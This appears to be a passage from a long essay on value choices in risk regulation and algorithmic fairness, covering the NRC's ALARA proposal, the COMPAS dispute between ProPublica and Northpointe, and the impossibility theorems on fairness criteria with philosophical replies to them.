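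The NRC proposed to drop ALARA. It argued that facilities had come to treat every available way of reducing a dose as compulsory, however small the benefit, and that their spending on this varied widely and generally exceeded the agency's own benchmark. It suggested that this caution, by holding back nuclear power, might do society more harm than the radiation. Facilities would instead follow a "graded approach", in which doses above set levels trigger stricter precautions. The NRC estimated that the change would save the industry about $9.5 million a year.

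The NRC presented the graded approach as less subjective than ALARA. Fixed trigger levels are easier to apply consistently, and a reactor designer can plan around them. But choosing the levels means deciding which reductions in a possible risk are not worth requiring. Each facility now makes that judgement for itself, and the NRC would instead make it once for everyone. Although the order that prompted the change gave scientific objections as its reason, the agency's view of the linear model had changed little since 2021, while its view of how much burden caution justifies had changed a good deal.

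NRC chairman Ho Nieh told reporters that the agency was "just removing the ambiguity" (McDermott, 2026, *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*). The basic dose limits would stay the same, but facilities could apply for higher public limits case by case, and workers could exceed some annual limits if their totals over several years stayed low enough.

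The Department of Energy, which has its own reactors, had already dropped ALARA. AIP reported that final NRC rules under the order were due in November 2026. The NRC published one on 3 November, but it concerns contested licensing hearings, not radiation (National Law Review, *Navigating Nuclear*, 2026).

Public comments on the radiation proposal divided over both the science and the policy. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, asked for a scientific reassessment of the linear model with a deadline. McGuire, writing for the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which promotes advanced reactors, supported keeping the model but had concerns about other parts of the rule. The Union of Concerned Scientists, in *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk*, objected that the NRC was weakening protection while confirming the science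 behind it. That group and the NRC largely agree on the shape of the risk curve but disagree about whether a facility should have to reduce a dose that is already legal.

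## 2012 to 2016: fairness metrics in machine learning and the COMPAS dispute

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission said openly that adopting the linear model was a policy choice. Computer scientists who took up fairness about twenty years later mostly hoped to find a correct definition that an algorithm could enforce. In 2016, a public dispute over COMPAS, a risk score used in American courts, showed how much the choice of definition mattered.

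### Treating similar people similarly

*Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011; published in conference proceedings in 2012) begins with online advertising. It cites a *Wall Street Journal* report about a company that tracked people's browsing, location and shopping and sorted them into 66 groups, one of them called "White Picket Fences". The bank Capital One used the groups to decide which credit cards to show each visitor to its website. Such sorting could illegally steer members of minorities towards worse offers.

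Deleting race from the data would not prevent discrimination, because other details, such as shopping habits, can reveal it. Dwork and colleagues also thought that requiring equal selection rates was not enough. A lender that wanted to avoid Black customers could offer loans to the same share of Black and white applicants but choose the Black applicants least likely to repay, then use their defaults to justify avoiding Black customers.

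*Fairness Through Awareness* (2012) proposed that a system should treat similar people similarly. This requires a *similarity metric*, which gives each pair of people a distance between 0 (alike for the purpose at hand) and 1 (entirely different). The system assigns each person a probability of each outcome, and the probabilities for two people may differ by no more than the distance between them. If two loan applicants are 0.1 apart and the bank approves one with a probability of 70%, it must approve the other with a probability between 60% and 80%. Within these limits, the bank can use a standard optimisation method to find the approval probabilities that suit it best.

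The rule protects each individual, which a comparison of group averages cannot do. But someone has to choose the metric, and the rule can be enforced with whichever one they choose. Suppose one university applicant scored 1300 on the SAT at a well-funded school, and another scored 1200 at a poor school while working in the evenings. Under a metric based on scores, the two are some distance apart, and the university may favour the first. Under a metric based on what people achieve with the opportunities they had, the two may be close together, in which case the university could not favour the first.

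Dwork and colleagues wrote that the similarity metric should ideally express the truth about who is similar, and otherwise the best approximation "as agreed upon by society". They expected a regulator to impose it or a civil rights organisation to propose it, and wanted it to be public and open to revision. They called justifying the assumption that such a metric is available one of the most challenging parts of their framework. They thought machine learning could help to build a metric within one group, but that comparing people from different groups might need human insight. Disputes about discrimination depend on those comparisons. Their example of an adjusted metric was colleges adding points to the SAT scores of disadvantaged students. The number of points to add is the same kind of choice as Darlington's half a grade point.

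Later researchers returned to the missing metric. *Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics* (2021) says the definition raises the obvious question of what "similar" means, and mentions a proposal to have a human arbiter answer it. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) considers a system that can sample the metric only for some pairs of people. Samples cannot guarantee the original rule for everyone, so the paper develops a weaker guarantee. A developer then needs fewer judgements of similarity, but still has to decide whose judgements to collect.

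The framework also contained a conflict between treating similar people similarly and selecting people from different groups at equal rates. Dwork and colleagues proved that the first ensures the second only if the metric places the two groups close together. When the groups are far apart, an institution that wants equal rates has to treat some similar people differently. They offered a version of their method for this case, called "fair affirmative action".

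### Equalized odds

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) uses outcomes instead of a metric. Its main criterion, *equalized odds*, allows a prediction to depend on a person's group only through the outcome it is meant to predict. For a yes-or-no prediction, this means that groups must have the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate. A looser version, *equal opportunity*, is the same as Cole's 1973 rule and compares only people with the favourable outcome, such as applicants who would repay a loan.

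Hardt, Price and Srebro objected to equal selection rates partly because even a perfect predictor can fail to meet them, as Darlington's formulas had already implied. A perfect predictor always satisfies equalized odds, which becomes easier to meet as predictions improve.

Hardt and colleagues also showed how to repair an existing tool without retraining it. The operator changes some decisions at random, using the probabilities for each group that equalize the error rates with the least damage. The library's tool already has equal false negative rates, but its false positive rate is four times as high for students as for retired people. The librarian cannot lower the students' rate without missing more late students. If she counts every mistake equally, the best repair leaves the students' flags alone, cancels about 11% of the retired people's flags, and flags about 16% of the unflagged retired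 people at random. Twelve more punctual retired people then pay a deposit, and no student is better off. The repair also breaks predictive parity, because only 43% of flagged retired people would be late, compared with 75% of flagged students.

Hardt and colleagues consider the lost accuracy useful because it shifts the burden of poor predictions from the disadvantaged group to the operator, who can recover the accuracy by gathering better information. That argument is reasonable when the operator can afford to improve the tool. In the library, though, retired borrowers would share the burden until the operator improved the tool.

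Hardt and colleagues proved another limit of the criterion. It uses only the prediction, the outcome and the group. Two situations can match exactly on these statistics but have different causes, so that people would call one fair and the other unfair, and no test of this kind can tell them apart. Hunter and Schmidt had made a similar point in 1976 when they asked for causal analysis. The criterion also assumes that the recorded outcome is correct. A bank usually finds out whether a borrower repaid, but a court finds out only whether police arrested someone.

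### ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS

When Hardt and colleagues released their paper in October 2016, there was already a public dispute about the false positive rates of COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a commercial tool that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending. It was sold by Northpointe, which later became part of equivant. Defendants answer a questionnaire, usually within a day of entering jail, and officials take some of the answers from public records. The software produces scores from 1 to 10 for the risks of reoffending, of violent reoffending and of failing to appear in court. Northpointe labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. Broward County in Florida used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial. Some judges elsewhere consulted them at sentencing, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed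 under conditions in July 2016.

On 23 May 2016 the non-profit news organisation ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, an investigation by Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) whose headline called the COMPAS software "biased against blacks". ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains how the reporters obtained, through a public-records request, the scores of all 18,610 people whom Broward County had assessed in 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 assessed before trial. They matched these people by name and date of birth to criminal records up to April 2016. They checked 400 cases and found errors in about 4%.

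ProPublica counted people as reoffending if they had a new arrest within two years, leaving out traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date. Northpointe's guide for practitioners used the same two-year period. To calculate error rates, the reporters treated every medium or high score as a prediction that the person would reoffend. Their sample had 3,696 Black defendants and 2,454 white defendants who they believed had two years of records.

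| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Medium or high score, new arrest | 1,369 | 505 |
| Medium or high score, no new arrest | 805 | 349 |
| Low score, new arrest | 532 | 461 |
| Low score, no new arrest | 990 | 1,139 |

Among defendants with no new arrest, COMPAS had given a medium or high score to 805 of 1,795 Black defendants (45%) and 349 of 1,488 white defendants (23%). These percentages are the false positive rates. Among defendants who did have a new arrest, COMPAS had given a low score to 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants.

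ProPublica also compared defendants with the same sex, age, criminal history and later record, and found that Black defendants were 45% more likely than white ones to get a medium or high score. Other results in the analysis gave less support to the headline. COMPAS ranked defendants by risk about equally well in both groups, and among those with medium or high scores, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants were arrested again.

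### The replies

Northpointe replied in July 2016 with a technical report that used ProPublica's data. equivant's *Response to ProPublica*, which summarizes that report, lists "several statistical and technical errors" in the journalists' work and says they led to "a false conclusion of racial bias". Northpointe mainly objected that ProPublica's measures did not account for the groups' different base rates.

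Northpointe grouped defendants by their score instead of by whether they were arrested again. In ProPublica's table, 37% of Black defendants and 41% of white defendants with medium or high scores had no new arrest. Among those with low scores, 35% of Black defendants and 29% of white defendants did have a new arrest. These gaps are much smaller than those in the false positive and false negative rates, and the first favours Black defendants. Northpointe concluded that COMPAS had predictive parity and was equally accurate for both groups. It was defending COMPAS as the librarian defended her tool, while ProPublica had raised the same objection as the punctual student.

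In September, a journal of the federal courts' probation service published a sharper criticism by Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*. Lowenkamp worked for the administrative office of the federal courts. The three said they were not endorsing COMPAS or the use of risk scores at sentencing, but worried that "faulty statistics and data analysis" would turn policymakers against tools that could help reduce imprisonment. They thought risk scores should be compared with the existing justice system, which might be more biased than any score.

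They reanalysed 5,278 of the defendants with the method psychologists use for educational tests, checking whether a given COMPAS score corresponds to the same rate of new arrests for both races. They called this "the standard for examining predictive bias", and it is essentially Cleary's criterion of 1966. COMPAS met it, since adding race to the score did not significantly improve the predictions.

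| COMPAS category | New arrests, Black defendants | New arrests, white defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 35% | 29% |
| Medium | 56% | 53% |
| High | 75% | 73% |

COMPAS also ranked defendants about equally well within each group. If someone randomly picked one Black defendant who was arrested again and one who was not, the first would have the higher score about 70% of the time. For white defendants, the figure was 69%.

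### Disputes that evidence could settle

Much of the argument was about matters that further checking could resolve, and neither side was right about all of them.

Flores and colleagues objected that ProPublica had tested COMPAS on people awaiting trial, although Northpointe had designed the reoffending scales for people on probation or parole. ProPublica answered that Broward County used the scores mainly before trial. Both statements can be correct, because a study of people awaiting trial can be a good test of how the county used COMPAS but a poorer test of the tool itself.

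Northpointe and its defenders also objected to grouping medium scores with high ones, which raises the false positive rate. ProPublica replied that, according to Northpointe's manual, medium and high scores both "garner more interest from supervision agencies" than low ones. It then repeated the calculation, counting only high scores as predictions of reoffending. The false positive rates fell to 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white ones. ProPublica described this disparity as starker. The ratio of the Black rate to the white rate had risen from about two to about three, but the gap had halved, from about 21 percentage points to 11. Flores and colleagues published tables that show the same pattern, so a different cut point would not have removed the disparity.

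Choosing the cut point also involves a value judgement, as Flores and colleagues recognised. They wrote that some people might prefer to count only high scores, since this labels fewer people as dangerous, while people with a "low tolerance for recidivism and victimization" would prefer to include medium ones.

Flores and colleagues had the better argument on one statistical point. ProPublica had reported that a high score raised the risk of a new arrest less for Black defendants than for white ones, and called the difference "almost statistically significant". The p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least this large by chance if there were no real one, was 0.0578. With more than 10,000 people in the analysis, even trivial differences often have p-values below the usual threshold of 0.05, so a p-value above it is weak evidence of a real difference.

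ProPublica admitted that four of the 10,985 records in one of its analyses had overlapping dates, and said that removing them would change nothing. It made a more serious mistake in its reply. To show that it had allowed for base rates, it cited *likelihood ratios*, which measure how much a medium or high score should raise the estimated odds of a new arrest. The odds rise by a factor of 2.23 for white defendants and 1.61 for Black defendants. ProPublica took this to mean that white defendants with these scores are more likely to reoffend than Black defendants with them. But in its own table, 59% of the white defendants with these scores were arrested again, compared with 63% of the Black defendants. The scores raise the odds more for white defendants, but their odds start lower.

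### The dispute over the criterion

Other accusations of technical error were disagreements about what fairness requires. Flores and colleagues complained that ProPublica had its variables backwards, because it used later arrests to predict scores that COMPAS had assigned beforehand. ProPublica was checking whether Black and white defendants who went on to have the same record had received the same scores. Its order of variables would be absurd for forecasting crime, but it suits that comparison. Flores and colleagues instead checked whether Black and white defendants with the same scores went on to have the same record. Darlington had shown in 1971 that exchanging score and outcome in this way produces a different criterion of fairness.

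ProPublica and Northpointe also disagreed about base rates. In ProPublica's data, the base rate of recidivism was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Northpointe argued that a competent analysis must account for this difference, and that a higher false positive rate among Black defendants was therefore not evidence of bias. ProPublica focused on the burden on Black defendants who would not reoffend. They were almost twice as likely as white defendants who would not reoffend to get a score that might keep them in jail, and they are no less innocent of future crimes because other people in their group have more arrests. More data would not settle whether a county should prioritize their complaint or a score that corresponds to the same risk for everyone.

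Each side therefore called the other's analysis wrong, although both sets of published figures could be true at once. Mathematicians gave the precise reason later in 2016. Flores and colleagues came close to saying that the dispute was partly about values when they quoted the view that whether to use risk scores in criminal justice is a matter of "social policy, not statistical inference". But they applied this only to the use of the scores, and treated the definition of bias as something the testing profession had already settled.

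### An error that both sides missed

Three years later, *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) identified a mistake in the widely used ProPublica data. ProPublica's criminal records ended on 1 April 2016, so it could follow people for two years only if the county had scored them by 1 April 2014. ProPublica correctly removed people scored after that date who had no new arrest, but kept 998 who had one. This raised the two-year rearrest rate in the data from 36.2% to 45.1%.

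| | Black, original | Black, corrected | White, original | White, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51% | 43% | 39% | 30% |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 44.8% | 23.5% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 27.9% | 47.7% | 48.8% |
| Medium or high scores followed by a new arrest | 63% | 55% | 59% | 49% |

The false positive rates stayed the same because they depend only on people without a new arrest, and ProPublica had selected those people correctly. The false negative rates hardly changed because the 998 extra people had a similar mix of scores to the other people with new arrests. The figures Northpointe relied on changed more. After the correction, about half of the white defendants with medium or high scores had no new arrest, and the racial gap in this measure grew from about four percentage points to six.

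Northpointe, Flores and colleagues, and many computer scientists had worked from ProPublica's files without noticing the mistake. The files became perhaps the most widely used data in research on algorithmic fairness. Barenstein thought the mistake might matter little in practice, since Northpointe had not built COMPAS from these data.

Even with his correction, both sides' analyses use a new arrest as a proxy for a new crime, which Flores and colleagues listed among the limitations of their study. If police in Broward County arrested Black residents more readily than white residents for the same conduct, some Black defendants counted as correct predictions had done nothing worse than white defendants counted as false positives. Neither side could detect this from its data, because the records don't distinguish people who committed crimes without being arrested from people who committed none.

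## 2016 onward: proofs that fairness criteria conflict, and what they establish

While ProPublica and Northpointe were arguing about COMPAS in 2016, several teams of researchers proved that if two groups have different base rates, no imperfect tool can meet all the criteria the two sides relied on. The proofs alone don't show that choosing a criterion is a moral or political decision, although many people drew that conclusion and it may be right.

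### Predictive parity and error rates

The simplest proof, in Chouldechova's *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), concerns tools that either flag a person or don't. Such a tool has predictive parity if its positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged people who have the outcome, is the same in every group.

Suppose a clinic wants to predict which patients will miss appointments so that it can give their slots to others. It tests a tool for a month without acting on the flags. One thousand of its patients travel by bus, and half of them miss their appointments. Another thousand drive, and 30% miss theirs. In both groups the tool has a PPV of 60% and a false negative rate (FNR) of 40%. These figures determine each group's false positive rate (FPR).

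1. In a group of N people with a base rate of *p*, *p* × N people have the outcome, and the tool flags a share 1 − FNR of them. Of the 500 bus patients who miss their appointments, it flags 300.
2. For every person the tool flags correctly, it flags (1 − PPV)/PPV people wrongly. For bus patients this is 0.4/0.6, or two for every three, which makes 200.
3. The false positive rate is the number of wrongly flagged people divided by the (1 − *p*) × N people without the outcome. For bus patients it is 200 out of 500, or 40%.

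N cancels out, which leaves Chouldechova's formula:

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

For drivers, the formula gives 0.3/0.7 × 0.4/0.6 × 0.6, or 17%, which means the tool wrongly flags 120 of the 700 drivers who keep their appointments. PPV and FNR are the same for both groups, so the difference in false positive rates comes entirely from *p*/(1 − *p*), which is 1 for bus patients and about 0.43 for drivers.

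If the clinic wants equal false positive rates, it has to give up something else. It could raise the drivers' rate to 40% by flagging 280 of the 700 who keep their appointments. But if it still flags the same 180 drivers who miss theirs, the PPV for drivers will fall to 39% (180 of 460). Or it could lower the bus patients' rate to 17% and keep their PPV at 60%, but then it could flag only about 129 of the 500 who miss their appointments.

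| What the clinic equalizes | FPR (bus, drivers) | FNR (bus, drivers) | PPV (bus, drivers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPV and FNR | 40%, 17% | 40%, 40% | 60%, 60% |
| FPR and FNR | 40%, 40% | 40%, 40% | 60%, 39% |
| FPR and PPV | 17%, 17% | 74%, 40% | 60%, 60% |

The formula also shows how much of a disparity base rates can explain. In ProPublica's data, the false positive rate for Black defendants was 1.9 times the rate for white defendants. The difference in base rates would have made it about 1.6 times as high even if COMPAS had had the same PPV and FNR for both groups.

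### The theorem about scores

Many tools produce probabilities instead of flags. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, considered three conditions for such scores:

- *Calibration within groups*: the scores are calibrated in each group separately.
- *Balance for the positive class*: people who have the outcome get the same average score in each group.
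- *Balance for the negative class*: people who do not have the outcome get the same average score in each group.

The two balance conditions are versions of equal false negative and false positive rates. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a score can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates.

The clinic's figures are enough to see why. If 100 patients have a calibrated score of 0.6, their scores add up to 60, and 60 of them miss their appointments. The same holds at every score, so a group's scores must add up to the number of its members who miss appointments. This is 500 for bus patients and 300 for drivers. Let *x* be the average score of patients who come and *y* the average score of patients who don't. The balance conditions require *x* and *y* to be the same in both groups, so

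500*x* + 500*y* = 500 for bus patients, and

700*x* + 300*y* = 300 for drivers.

The only solution is *x* = 0 and *y* = 1, so the tool would have to be perfect, giving a score of 0 to everyone who comes and 1 to everyone who doesn't. If half of the drivers also missed their appointments, the two equations would be identical and would have other solutions. For instance, the clinic could give every patient a score of 0.5, which would meet all three conditions but wouldn't help the clinic decide whose slot to give away.

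Darlington had found a similar conflict in 1971, but his formulas applied to correlations. Kleinberg and colleagues assumed nothing about how the data arose or how the scores were calculated, so their theorem also applies to a judge who estimates each defendant's risk by intuition. The same reasoning rules out equal average scores across groups, because a group's calibrated scores must average to its base rate.

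### Small deviations

Few people would object if false positive rates differed by one percentage point, so it matters whether the conflict persists when the criteria only have to be met approximately. Kleinberg and colleagues proved in a second theorem that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the groups have nearly equal base rates. As the allowed deviation shrinks to zero, so does the permitted distance from one of these cases. The theorem leaves open whether allowing a deviation of five or ten points would be useful.

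For the clinic, the answer depends on how large a gap it allows and how accurate its tool is. A PPV of 65% for bus patients and 55% for drivers, with FNRs of 45% and 35%, gives false positive rates of 30% and 23%, so no gap is larger than ten points. If the clinic allows gaps of only five points in PPV and FNR around the same averages, the false positive rates differ by about 15 points. A more accurate tool would also help. With a PPV of 90% and an FNR of 10% in both groups, the false positive rates would be 10% and 4%.

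*The Possibility of Fairness* (2023) concludes that practitioners can aim to satisfy several criteria at once, and that the limits on doing so may be "over-stated or even self-imposed". *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) describes experiments on 18 real-world datasets in which many models approximately satisfied criteria that conflict in theory, once small disparities were allowed. Developers still need a way to find such models, which *The Possibility of Fairness* leaves as an open question.

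Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, relaxed calibration in a different way, to a condition called Spanning. Every calibrated score meets this condition, but unlike calibration, it is compatible with equalized odds outside trivial cases.

These results weaken the claim that every developer faces a painful choice. Some will find a tool that comes close enough to meeting every criterion to satisfy nearly everyone. But somebody still has to decide how close is enough. If false positive rates differ by ten points, then for every 1,000 punctual people in each group, 100 more people in one group than in the other lose their appointments.

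### From a proof to a value choice

The theorems establish that certain fairness criteria conflict, but not that choosing between them involves values. When two clocks show different times, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't make the time of day a matter of values. Similarly, one of the conflicting criteria might be a mistaken measure of fairness.

Kleinberg and colleagues avoided this question. They wrote that they did not intend to recommend how to handle conflicts between the criteria, and concluded only that almost any risk score is open to "natural criticisms on the grounds of bias". Chouldechova called fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one" in her introduction, but her formula doesn't depend on that claim.

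The conflict between fairness criteria forces a value choice only if at least two of the conflicting criteria matter morally. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, observed that a large technical literature assumed that at least two do. He and another philosopher, Brian Hedden, argued that this assumption is false.

### The case for calibration alone

Long's main example is a teacher who marks papers from two discussion groups. Each paper deserves either an A or a B. In the first group, 20 papers deserve an A and 10 deserve a B, and in the second the numbers are reversed. The teacher marks both groups by the same standard, and in each group 80% of the Bs she gives are correct. She gives 10 Bs in the first group, 2 of them wrongly, and 20 in the second, 4 of them wrongly.

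A student in the second group who deserved an A but got a B could complain that this happened to 4 of the 10 students in his group who deserved an A, compared with 2 of 20 in the other group. These are false positive rates of 40% and 10%. Long thinks the student can complain about the wrong grade, but not that the teacher was unfair to his group, because a B was equally likely to be a mistake in either group. The rates differ because his group had more papers that deserved a B and fewer that deserved an A.

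Long thinks fairness depends on whether the threshold at which a decision-maker acts reflects the interests of the people affected. In the simplest version of his account, the threshold is the harm of a false positive divided by the combined harm of a false positive and a false negative. If taking a slot from a patient who would have come is three times as bad as leaving a slot empty, the clinic should give away a slot only when the patient is at least 75% likely to miss it.

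This explains why calibration matters to him. Suppose a score of 8 means an 80% chance of a new arrest for white defendants but 60% for Black defendants. If a court doesn't know this and detains everyone who scores 8 or more, a Black defendant with an 8 has a 40% chance of being detained needlessly, compared with 20% for a white defendant. The court is in effect using a lower risk threshold for Black defendants, as if detaining them needlessly mattered less.

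Equalizing false positive rates also requires different thresholds, but Long objects that these thresholds would depend on base rates rather than on how much the errors hurt. He imagines a city that gives cash to people with a high risk of rearrest. Under equal false positive rates, Black defendants would need a higher risk than white defendants to receive the money. Long does accept different thresholds if errors do more harm to one group. For example, pretrial detention may do more damage to Black defendants and their communities, which would be a reason to require stronger evidence before detaining them.

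Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, made a more general argument with coins. Each person receives a coin labeled with its true chance of landing heads and is randomly assigned to one of two rooms. An algorithm uses the number on the label as the person's score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5. Hedden considers this algorithm perfectly fair, and no other algorithm could be expected to predict as well.

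In room A, 12 people have coins labeled 0.75 and 8 have coins labeled 0.125. In room B, 10 people have coins labeled 0.6 and 10 have coins labeled 0.4. Suppose the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels indicate, so 10 people in each room get heads.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate of heads | 50% | 50% |
| Average score of people who got heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score of people who got tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |
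| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Predictions of heads that were correct | 75% | 60% |
| People predicted to get heads | 60% | 50% |

Hedden listed eleven statistical criteria of fairness. The algorithm meets only calibration within groups and violates the other ten, including predictive parity, even though the base rates are equal. Under the theorem, equal base rates make it possible to meet all three of Kleinberg and colleagues' conditions, but an accurate score may still fail to meet them. The algorithm makes more mistakes in room B only because the coins there are closer to 50–50.

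Hedden limits his conclusion by allowing that violating the other criteria may still be evidence that something, such as an algorithm's use of race, is unfair. He also doubts that calibration is enough for fairness, and Long agrees. In the clinic example, if every bus patient got a score of 0.5 and every driver got 0.3, the scores would be perfectly calibrated in each group. But with a threshold of 0.4, the clinic would give away every bus patient's slot and no driver's.

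Hedden would probably call this clinic unfair because it uses group membership and ignores everything else about its patients. But he recognises that banning the use of group membership can conflict with calibration. If the coins had no labels, and people knew only that coins in room A land heads 10% of the time and coins in room B 30%, the only calibrated prediction would depend on the room. Hedden would then be inclined to keep calibration and drop the ban.

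### The case for error rates

Hertweck (2023), in *People are not coins*, summarises a reply she wrote with Viganò, Heitz and Loi. They argue that morally different types of prediction call for different fairness constraints, so Hedden's result for coins need not carry over to people. The two cases differ because the label on a coin is a fact about that coin, while a defendant's score is an estimate based on how other people with similar records behaved. No one has the true labels for people, and the quality of the estimate depends on which information people chose to collect.

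Hedden needs only one fair algorithm that violates a criterion to show that fairness does not always require it. But fairness might still require the criterion for groups such as races, which, as he says, have a history of oppression that his rooms lack. His example also leaves out the people responsible for the quality of the predictions. If the clinic could predict bus patients' absences better by asking about their work shifts but didn't bother, a punctual bus patient would have a stronger complaint than someone in room B.

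Chouldechova showed how unequal error rates lead to unequal treatment. Suppose everyone the tool flags gets a heavier penalty and everyone else gets a lighter one. Among people without the outcome, the difference between two groups' average penalties is the difference between the heavier and lighter penalties times the difference between the groups' false positive rates. If the clinic made flagged patients wait three more weeks, punctual patients who come by bus would wait an extra 1.2 weeks on average, and punctual patients who drive would wait about an extra half a week.

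Long doesn't deny that such burdens exist. His disagreement with those who defend error rates is largely about when to judge the procedure. He judges the clinic by what it could know when it decided. At that point it doesn't know who will come, and it treats patients with the same score alike. Chouldechova's calculation counts the burdens afterward, by what patients actually did, and punctual bus patients bore more of the burden of the clinic's uncertainty.

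The legal scholar Deborah Hellman argued in 2020 that calibration concerns what people should believe, while fairness concerns how they should act. She recommended comparing the ratio of false positives to false negatives in each group, because it suggests how a decision-maker weighs the two kinds of mistake. COMPAS wrongly gave medium or high scores to about three Black defendants for every two it wrongly scored as low risk. For white defendants, the ratio was about three to four. Hellman treats such a difference as a possible sign of unfairness, not proof. The ratio can differ even when a court uses the same threshold for everyone, because more people in one group may have high scores.

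In the clinic, the tool wrongly flags 200 bus patients and misses 200, and it wrongly flags 120 drivers and misses 120, so the ratio of the two errors is one to one in both groups. The ratio will be the same in both groups whenever they have equal PPV and equal FNR, whatever their base rates. But Hedden states the criterion as a ratio of error rates, not counts, and the clinic fails that version, with a ratio of 1 for bus patients and 0.43 for drivers.

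Others doubt that calibration deserves its special position. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, argues that people do not consider a lack of calibration unfair bias in ordinary hiring, and that it is hard to see why algorithms should be different. For example, an interviewer's "strong" rating might be right more often for accountants than for engineers, and few engineers would call that discrimination. Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, examine moral arguments for calibration and for equal error rates, and argue that the case for calibration depends on whether one group ends up worse off than another.

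In a talk abstract published in *Measuring Fraud and Fairness*, Sharad Goel criticises all the main fairness criteria. Goel says that requiring equal error rates can harm the groups it was meant to protect, and that calibration provides little guarantee of equitable decisions.

If Hedden and Long are right, the choice between the criteria in the theorem has a correct answer, and an institution can't simply pick the criterion it prefers. But they reach that answer by asking who has a legitimate complaint, which no statistical test could settle, so the choice is value-laden even if it has a correct answer. On Long's position, decision-makers also have to weigh the harm of each kind of error to set a threshold, which is another value-laden question.

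### Rival beliefs about the data

The disputes so far rest on the assumption that the recorded outcomes are accurate. Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016) argued in *On the (im)possibility of fairness* that people may prefer different methods because they disagree about how accurate the records are. They distinguished between what a decision-maker wants to know about people, what can be observed, and the decision itself.

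Friedler and colleagues proved that two worldviews about data call for different methods. One, "what you see is what you get", is that the observations reflect the truth. The other, "we're all equal", is that the groups do not really differ in the relevant way, so any gap in the data comes from bias in how society produced it. If the observations are accurate, treating similar individuals similarly is fair, and adjusting decisions to equalize groups is unfair. If they contain structural bias, treating people with similar records similarly passes the bias on, and only a method that compares groups can prevent discrimination.

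Suppose the clinic's receptionist records anyone who arrives more than ten minutes late as absent, and the buses often run late. Bus patients might then be as determined to come as drivers, even though their recorded base rate is 50% and the drivers' is 30%. Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem would apply to the records but not to what the clinic wants to know, because the real base rates would be equal. The clinic couldn't use the exception for equal base rates unless it could find out who had really tried to come.

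Courts have a harder problem than the clinic. Arrest records may be biased, and, as *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) notes, usually nobody can measure how often people really reoffend. A researcher must therefore assume a worldview, much as a regulator must assume a model of low-dose radiation, and the choice depends partly on which mistake would be worse.

Some of the disagreement would remain even if the records were perfect. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) argues that the conflict is not really between protecting individuals and protecting groups, because both kinds of measure come in versions that suit either view of why base rates differ. It associates equal calibration with the view that the differences come from personal choices or some other morally harmless cause. If patients who travel by bus miss appointments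 because the service is poor, perfect records would confirm that they miss more appointments, but would not show whether they should bear the consequences.

### Changing the decision instead of the criterion

In *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, Green (2022) accepts the theorem but thinks people have drawn too broad a conclusion from it. The theorem rules out meeting every criterion while making decisions about individuals in an unequal society. It looks like a limit on fairness itself only if we treat the rest of society as fixed. Green calls this narrow approach "formal algorithmic fairness" and compares it to a college admissions contest that judges every applicant by the same standard and ignores the schools they went to.

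Green argues that even a perfect tool would not make pretrial detention just. It would have no false positives or false negatives, so it would meet every condition in the theorem. But Black defendants have a higher rate of rearrest, which he attributes to past and present discrimination, so a court that detained everyone the tool flagged would still jail them at a higher rate. The argument depends on whether it is just to jail people for what they are likely to do, especially when injustice has made them more likely to do it, and not on the mathematics.

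Green recommends two kinds of reform, one to reduce the disparities that exist before the decision and one to reduce the harm that the decision does. In admissions, this means improving the schools that Black students attend and making it easier to live well without a degree. For the clinic, the first reform might be a better bus service, and the second might be to offer flagged patients a lift or a phone appointment instead of giving their slots away. The false positive rates would still be 40% and 17%, but a false positive would be an unnecessary offer of help.

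These reforms avoid the dilemma by changing its premises or lowering its stakes, so they don't refute the theorem. They also take time, and a judge who has to decide today whether to release a defendant can't wait for better schools and must act on some threshold. Still, Green's argument shows that a developer's choice between criteria is only part of the decision, and that officials may have better options than any of the criteria offer.

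Fazelpour and Lipton (2020), in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, make a related objection using political philosophy. In *ideal theory*, philosophers describe a perfectly just world and judge the real one against it. Fazelpour and Lipton argue that fairness researchers do the same on a small scale by choosing a kind of equality that a just world would have, measuring the distance from it and adjusting the algorithm to reduce that distance. In *non-ideal theory*, philosophers start with a particular injustice, then ask what caused it and who should correct it.

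On this view, the impossibility theorems confirm that the world is unjust. A decision-maker controls only the predictions. The base rates, the records and the groups' circumstances result from many other people's actions, so it's unsurprising that one institution can't remove every disparity by itself. The theorems also expose a weakness in ideal theory, because a decision-maker can't work out from a description of a just world which gap to close when closing one widens another.

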